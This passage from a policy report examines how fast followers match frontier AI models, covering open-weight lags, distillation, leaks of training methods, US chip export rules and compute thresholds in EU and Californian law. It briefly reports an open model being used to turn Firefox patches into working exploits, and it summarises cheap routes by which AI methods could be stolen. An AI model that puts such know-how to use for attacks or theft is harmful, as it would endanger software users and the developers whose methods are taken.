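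The published lags are too short for a government to use in planning its defences, but customers can use them as they are because they can't buy unreleased models.

Delays in independent testing, by contrast, can make the gap look larger than it is, because an older open-weight model often counts as the best available until newer ones are tested. Epoch AI said in October 2025 that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because it did not yet have enough results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

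### Near followers make the models, distant followers download them

The makers of the leading open-weight models are mostly near followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, nearly matching the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, eleven times as much. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 used slightly less training compute than Kimi K2.5, at a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP each.

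These companies are small only by comparison with the leaders. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI using far fewer resources, but a training run of this size still costs millions of dollars. Money doesn't guarantee a short lag, either. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but its Ergo was almost three months further behind. How the closest followers caught up, and how much of that was copying, is a separate question.

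A better example of a distant follower training its own models is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that built OLMo 2 13B with two universities and released it in December 2024. Training took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used 760 times as much for Grok 3, released two months later. OLMo 2 13B used only about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Epoch's October 2025 table has no index score for OLMo 2 13B, so the average lag does not cover such groups.

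The few dated examples of models trained on very small budgets suggest lags of years. Andrej Karpathy's $672 reproduction of GPT-2 came in 2024, five years after OpenAI's original. That gap is more than ten times the average lag on Epoch's index, but it is an upper limit on how long such a follower must wait, because nobody was trying to reproduce GPT-2 this cheaply as early as possible.

Distant followers trail by much less when they use open-weight models than when they train their own, although downloading a model doesn't teach them how to train the next one. A university group that can pay for the hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro the day its weights are released, with the same 64-day lag as Moonshot. But the group depends on a few companies continuing to release their best work. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every open-weight model before them. If American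 users lost access to Chinese models, their lag on Raschka's measure would rise from about three months to about six.

### What a very large open-weight model costs to run

Models with free weights still need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3's successor in the three-trillion class. At two bytes per parameter, K3 takes up 5,600 gigabytes, which would fill 70 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to 18 chips but can lower accuracy. At $3.50 an hour per chip, 18 chips would cost about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 a month. A real service would need more memory for the text it is processing.

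Paying a host by the token is cheaper for most users. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. At that price, $46,000 a month buys 4.6 billion output tokens, far more than a small company is likely to need. Moonshot's prices are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5, so open-weight models are no longer always much cheaper.

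AISI's hacking tests give the cost per completed task, which is a better guide than the price per token because some models need more tokens than others. Each row compares two models, and the cost per task covers only tasks that both solved every time.

| Closed model and its cost per task | Open-weight model and its cost per task | Lag on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 4 months |
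| Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 5 months |

A user who could wait five months therefore paid 45 times less for the same short tasks with DeepSeek. The price gap was wider on the long simulated attacks, where a run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and $85 with either Claude model. But DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and never at the frontier in hacking. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

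Other firms' computers can make up for a developer's shortage of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, as Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the weights let companies with spare chips serve the model instead. Fireworks, one company that sells access to AI models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A small company that uses such a host needs no chips of its own and, unlike a customer of a closed model, can move to another host if the first one raises its prices or shuts down.

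For some purposes, an individual can already afford the running cost. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions whose users had not yet received them. They put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

### One graphics card

Models that can run on a home computer trail the frontier by longer. The latest estimate Epoch AI lists, from August 2025, is that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

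Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch's general index as of May 2026. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level in April 2025, about ten months earlier. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The ten-month lag is a rough estimate because the model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and Epoch tested the hosted version, not a compressed copy on a home computer. Compression might lower the score, which would make the lag longer.

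## Case histories of AI methods being copied

Release dates show how long a follower took to match a leader, but not what the follower had to buy, learn or copy to do so. A few cases are documented in enough detail to show that too.

### GPT-3 and the 23-month wait

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied how it and eight similar models came about in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta set out deliberately to copy GPT-3 and published the result, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Researchers could then apply for its weights. Cottier estimated what the two projects used:

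| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Estimates of GPT-3's training cost are rough. Cottier's 90% interval for the final training run is $5 million to $33 million, and Pilz and colleagues' estimate of $4.6 million is just below that range.

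Meta released OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Roughly 16 of those months passed before Meta's project began. Meta then needed 78 days to produce the model and about four more months to publish it. Waiting made the job much cheaper, because Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and Nvidia had improved Megatron-LM, its free software for splitting a large model across many chips.

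Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle and engineering skill the second. In an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as wages. Money and skill can partly replace each other. A team with $10 million for compute could make mistakes and still succeed, and four people with two years' combined experience of training billion-parameter models would be enough. With $2 million, nearly everything had to work the first time, and Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware for that.

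A lack of ideas held most followers back less, because OpenAI and others had published the important ones. DeepMind and Google were exceptions because they already had the chips, data and engineers but had not fully grasped how useful a much larger language model would be. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to make the same discoveries, with an interval of one to 18 months.

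As far as Cottier could tell, no university, very small company or independent group built a comparable model on its own in those two years. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached a 20-billion-parameter model, using about a third of GPT-3's compute on computers that the cloud company CoreWeave provided free. Cottier has since written that OPT-175B probably shouldn't count as a successful replication either, so 23 months may be too short an estimate even for Meta.

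### AlphaFold 2, a run that a university could afford

In late November 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than any rival. On 15 July 2021 an academic team led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind published its full method the same day. Until then, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics knew the general outline of AlphaFold's design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

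RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to values Epoch read off a graph. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Epoch estimates this at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half of what DeepMind used.

GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, which is probably the main reason academics could copy AlphaFold 2 but not GPT-3. Baker's group had also worked on protein structure for more than two decades, so it already had the necessary skills. The missing details may explain part of the ten-point shortfall, though Epoch doesn't know how much either system would have gained from more compute.

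### Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI initially disclosed little about its method, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months.

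Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. The $5.6 million often quoted as the price of DeepSeek's achievement covers only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., RAND Corporation, 2026) points out that this figure leaves out all earlier research and experiments, and cites analysts who estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A university that read DeepSeek's paper would still have been far from able to repeat the work.

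OpenAI's announcement showed rivals that the approach worked. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put money and people into it. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks later.

The four-month lag is measured from release, but OpenAI's real lead was longer. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, dates OpenAI's work on the method, then called Q\*, to November 2023 at the latest. R1 came about 14 months after that, though the early version of OpenAI's method may have been much weaker than o1.

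### Muon, from a speed contest to very large models

Muon is an efficiency gain that spread in the opposite direction, from actors far from the frontier towards it. It is an optimiser, which updates a model's weights after each batch of training text. For about a decade, nearly everyone used Adam or its variant AdamW, which treat the weights as one long list of separate numbers. Muon works on whole matrices, the tables in which a network's layers store their weights.

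Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. If **G** is the latest suggested change to a weight matrix **W**, and **M** is a running total that fades old suggestions by a factor *μ*, then each step is

**M** ← *μ***M** + **G**

**W** ← **W** − *η* × polar(**M**)

where *η* sets the size of the step. The polar operation keeps the directions in **M** and sets every strength to 1, which stops a few strong directions from dominating what the model learns. Computing it exactly is slow, so Muon applies a polynomial to **M** five times over. The original version changes a strength *x* to 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.2.

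Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced the Muon optimizer to the NanoGPT speedrun on 4 October 2024. The record for training a small GPT-2 fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to the contest's record table, *modded-nanogpt*. A run of that length on eight H100 chips uses just over three chip-hours, so anyone with a modest budget could test the idea. By August 2026, many further changes had cut the record to 1.23 minutes. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes one of them, a better choice of polynomial by mathematicians at the institute.

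*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., February 2025) describes two changes that Moonshot AI had to make before Muon worked on large models. In longer runs, Muon's advantage shrank because some weights kept growing, so Moonshot pulled the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Muon's updates were also too small in large matrices and too large in small ones, so Moonshot scaled each update to the size of its matrix. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed for comparable performance. Moonshot released its code and a 16-billion-parameter model that it had trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens.

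In July 2025, nine months after Muon's first contest entry, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a variant of the optimizer. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Moonshot's success was partly luck, as *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The training software of the time happened to store weights in a way that suited Muon. Moonshot's design also kept most matrices small, which matters because Muon's extra work grows with the cube of a matrix's width. When Amsel and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on four chips, Muon's updates took 26 times as long as AdamW's. Their improvements, which they released as free software, cut this to four times. These figures exclude the rest of training, which usually takes most of the time.

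Muon may end up helping large developers most. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes experiments on two models, of 30 and 72 billion parameters, in which Muon's results kept improving as the batches of text grew, while AdamW's did not. Larger batches let a developer spread one training run over more chips, which doesn't help a developer who has only eight.

The leading closed laboratories don't publish which optimisers they use, so outsiders can't tell whether or when Muon reached them. Jordan now works at OpenAI, which shows how a gain can reach a leading laboratory when its inventor moves there. Muon is also unusual in having been adopted. Michael Crawshaw, a Flatiron researcher, told the Simons Foundation that past attempts to replace Adam form a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

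### Why a copied method may leave the gap unchanged

A new method that helps the leader and the follower equally leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged, but one that helps the follower more narrows the gap. If the leader has ten times the compute and only the follower becomes three times as efficient, the gap falls from ten to 3.3. A follower can also narrow the gap temporarily by adopting a method first. If it adopts a twofold gain six months before the leader, the gap is halved for those six months.

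Epoch applies this test to companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch considers three ways these companies might make up the difference: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models.

Epoch expects leaders to invent faster than followers. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and leaders can run many more of them. Leaders also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch puts the difference at about twofold even after allowing for living costs. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Still, scarcity gives followers a reason to invent, and they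 risk less money than leaders when they try something unproven in a full training run. DeepSeek, for example, developed more efficient versions of the transformer's attention mechanism and of reinforcement learning.

Even a follower that understands a new method on the day of its release needs time to copy it. Its next training run might take three months, and the leader moves on in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to find out what works even when they copy. Leaders copy too, particularly from companies that publish their methods. Epoch cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but an effect of that size is far from making up for a tenfold difference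 in compute.

These arguments assume that leaders notice useful methods and adopt them quickly, but Meta took 16 months to start copying GPT-3 even though it had the money.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours followers, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by further training several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on 800,000 examples written by its own model, R1. The table gives the scores that Epoch collected on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest; MATH, a collection of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

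| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model a fifth of R1's size scores 4.5 percentage points below R1 on MATH and 22 points below it on GPQA. The smallest distilled model scores 34% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Epoch calculates that distillation cut pre-training compute several-fold as measured by GPQA and more than a hundredfold as measured by MATH, and it warns against inferring a general saving from either test.

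Broader evidence suggests that distillation yields a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, though not all of that saving came from distillation. In blind comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

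R1's 800,000 training examples come to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $40,000 to generate at the $10 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small company could afford that, and it could start from free weights, as DeepSeek did with Qwen.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It alleged that MiniMax had collected them in over 10 million exchanges, which Epoch estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model could include answers written by other AI systems.

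Each model overuses certain words and phrases, so outsiders have searched models' writing for evidence that one was trained on another's outputs. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch doesn't know how much weight to give this analysis, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

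Distillation has limits even when nobody objects. Leaders can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also takes a lot of trial and error by the model itself, which requires many computers and practice tasks. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A follower also can't get ahead of a stronger model by training on its answers.

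### Secrecy and leaks

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less about their language models in the following years. OpenAI soon did, keeping GPT-4's methods almost entirely secret. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had already held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

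Many near followers still publish their methods. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and Moonshot released its Muon code. The leaders can read this work and combine it with their own methods, much as intelligence agencies could with public cryptography. Methods therefore probably now spread more easily from followers to leaders than from leaders to followers. Followers may become less open too. By April 2026, Alibaba was releasing most of its models but keeping the best ones closed.

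Keeping a method secret is harder than guarding a model's weights. Weights are a huge file that a company can keep on a few secure servers, while a method may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable methods are also short. Participants in a RAND workshop said that an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

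Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal or leak a method and asked 20 specialists in AI and security which kinds of attacker could use each one. The specialists thought even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some of them, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees. They worried most about people, including staff who say too much at conferences. The study collected expert opinion about what could happen and did not count how often methods actually leak.

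The RAND report describes five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, includes on-site living quarters, a ban on remote work and limits on travel. The specialists disagreed about whether such measures are worth the harm to research, which depends heavily on researchers combining each other's ideas.

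A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so most leaks would help developers just behind the frontier. The main exception is cheap methods for improving a model that is already trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could apply these to models that anyone can download.

In a post for Redwood Research, Buck guesses that an outsider would learn as much from seeing about the next 2.5 months of public news and rumour as from joining a leading AI company. This informal estimate was close to the median view of the company staff Buck had asked, and Buck would like someone to do a proper survey.

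The estimate also measures something narrower than a lag in methods, because Buck counts only information that would help make AI safe and considers technical advances the least important part of it. Buck talks to AI company researchers frequently, so someone at a small university without such contacts would be further behind. An employee, however, learns mainly one company's secrets and has to wait for news of the others like everybody else.

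Buck doubts that the leaders have many important secret methods, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. Buck acknowledges that distillation weakens this argument, because a model trained on a leader's outputs can score well even if its makers don't know the leader's methods. Some secrets have mattered, such as the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text, which Buck says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it in 2022.

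Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for now, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. If one company pulled well ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its own research, it would have less reason to release anything, and the advantage could grow again.

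## What the evidence means for chip controls and compute thresholds

Followers can read a leader's papers, train on its outputs or download a finished model, and each route lets them get a result with less compute than the leader used. Two kinds of policy nevertheless use compute to limit or identify powerful AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and several laws impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. Both kinds of policy changed in 2026.

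### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department controls chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS issued its first broad rule on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and extended it a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Between the two rules, Nvidia sold Chinese buyers the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as its H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The 2023 rule covered the H800 too. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

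In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system and extended the controls to the weights of some advanced closed models. In May, the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to send China chips like Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American buyers will not have to wait longer, and that shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of that chip's US sales. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips.

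In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the rental of chips abroad, which earlier rules had left open. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a lot of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence as well, unless the buyer is American. The rule also formally repeals the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

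"A lot of compute" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips in one data centre or a linked group. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score. A company that rented just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months.

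### Duties that begin at a FLOP count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Parliament Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). An amending law of May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, but not the duties on large models. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The Act may also cover models that their developers never release (Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

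American bills tend to set a higher threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

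In November 2026 California proposed going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. It also recommends letting officials order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

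If an H100 costs $3.50 an hour and runs at a third of its rated speed, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $30 million, and the 10^26 threshold about $300 million. Both sums are far beyond a university or a small company, but well-funded rivals of the leaders can afford the smaller one.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, the compute needed for that ability after *t* years is 10^26 / 3^*t*. It drops below California's threshold almost at once. It reaches the EU's when 3^*t* = 10, so

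*t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

How long the ability stays above 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only about 20-fold in roughly a decade. At that rate, the ability would stay above the threshold for 7.7 years, or 8.5 years if the gain is spread over the full eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The table adds two of their intermediate rates.

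| Gain per year | Size of run the rate comes from | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | assumed for all sizes | 2.1 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2.1-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.6-fold | 10^18 FLOP | 4.9 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.35-fold | 10^16 FLOP | 7.7 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last row is not a sound basis for forecasting how long a legal threshold will last, because the runs behind it were ten billion times smaller than those California regulates. It only shows how much the forecast depends on scale. No published experiment measures the rate for runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The rates from larger runs are higher mainly because of the move to the transformer, which every large developer has already made, so the historical rate for large runs may not continue either.

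One recent pair of models suggests much faster erosion than any row of the table. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 within six months, using about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold and below California's, and that Kimi K2.5 is below both. At a threefold gain per year, an elevenfold reduction would take about 2.2 years. Moonshot may have needed less time because it could learn from other companies' methods and possibly from their models' outputs, and because GPT-5 may have used its compute inefficiently. Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5 is also rough.

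Distillation weakens thresholds in ways yearly rates don't capture. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that somebody else used. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, but that is tiny compared with the compute used to train the model that wrote it. New York's legislature tried to address this in a bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The examples behind DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models would cost only about $40,000 to generate.

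Whether this erosion matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A threshold can still identify the few companies at the frontier, where new dangers probably appear first, because those companies keep training larger models. It becomes less suitable for covering every model with a particular dangerous ability, because a growing number of such models will fall below it. SB 53 mostly serves the first purpose, though the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller developers, or from behind the frontier, may later pose a catastrophic risk.

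### Whether chip controls keep followers behind

Supporters of chip controls can point out that algorithmic progress doesn't cancel a shortage of compute, because leaders benefit from the same progress. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz therefore expect large investors to reach dangerous capabilities first, and argue that limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute can sometimes buy time. By the catch-up formula, a control that cuts a follower's compute tenfold delays the follower by 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and its hardware doesn't improve.

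Gains that grow with scale strengthen the case for chip controls, since a developer with fewer chips also gets less out of the same method. Chips also determine how many copies of a finished model a company can run and how many experiments it can try. Better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs without changing the ratio between the numbers of copies two companies can run.

Critics of chip controls cite DeepSeek-V3, which took one-eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B. Sanderson and colleagues argue that it shows export controls can't fully prevent a country from building models close to the frontier. They add that some methods help at any scale, so a country with limited compute could keep improving its models even if it couldn't buy more chips.

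The V3 example shows what a skilled company can do with a fairly large supply of good chips, but it is much weaker evidence about a company with few or poor chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Those chips did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and were legal to sell to China until late 2023. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture of experts, one of V3's main sources of efficiency, as a method that gives its largest benefits to runs above about 10^23 FLOP. The elevenfold comparison also mixes differences in hardware and in several methods, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

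A comparison of large data centres suggests that the controls have held down China's supply of computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took all of Colossus 2 two months would take Horinger more than two years. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, at least until the November rule takes full effect.

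If the controls worked mainly by limiting followers' compute, the measured lags should have grown as the rules tightened. The evidence is mixed. The lag has shrunk on AISI's hacking tests and on yaroslavvb's index, though the index is unreliable for older models. In the independent analysis of 17 tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025, fifteen months after the ban on the H800, and has grown since.

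A growing lag would fit a ban that takes a year or two to affect training because companies first use up the chips they already own. AISI's results point the other way. None of these series can settle the question, since they contain few models and show only what happened with the controls in place. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up completely, or they might have made the same progress by the same routes. The January 2026 decision on the H200 is too recent to have fully affected released models, and the November rule has barely started. Companies that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

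By the simple formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about ten months if the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Measured lags for near followers are mostly three to seven months. Copying, distillation and tests that overstate followers' abilities could each explain part of the difference, and chip controls do little about any of them.

### Whether fewer chips mean fewer discoveries

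Chip controls could also slow the discovery of new methods, which would affect followers for longer than the loss of any single training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the total compute used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware involved. Among the innovations that took significant compute, the compute used roughly doubled each year.

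Barnett found that about half of the 36 could still have happened if each project had been limited either to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the gain, because the count gives minor and major innovations equal weight. Josephson guesses that methods whose value appears only in larger models account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, which would make the other half far more important. The transformer, however, was a major innovation that took little compute to develop. Its inventors estimated in 2017 that training the largest version in their paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and they used eight chips. Its greatest benefits came years later, in training runs a million times larger. Sanderson and colleagues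 therefore define a compute-dependent method by the scale at which it produces its benefits, not the scale at which it was discovered.

A limit on chips therefore seems to restrict the use of a major method more than its discovery. Muon is a later example. Its inventors developed it on eight H100s, and Moonshot then needed far more hardware to make it work at scale. But Barnett's catalogue includes only methods that succeeded. A laboratory with few chips might have had the same ideas and lacked the compute to find out which were worth keeping. The study covers pre-training, so it doesn't show how much compute it takes to discover better ways of training reasoning models.

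### Five remedies and their objections

The most direct remedy for erosion is to adjust the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. But lowering a threshold to keep up with algorithms soon becomes impractical. If 10^26 FLOP was right when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the equivalent threshold is 10^25 in early 2028 and 10^24 in spring 2030. A 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $3 million at today's prices, and less than $1 million by spring 2030 if hardware keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. The law would then cover universities and small companies. Raising the threshold to follow the frontier would spare them, but the law would miss new models with older dangerous abilities.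 Legislators also dislike delegating this decision. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition from SB 53, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

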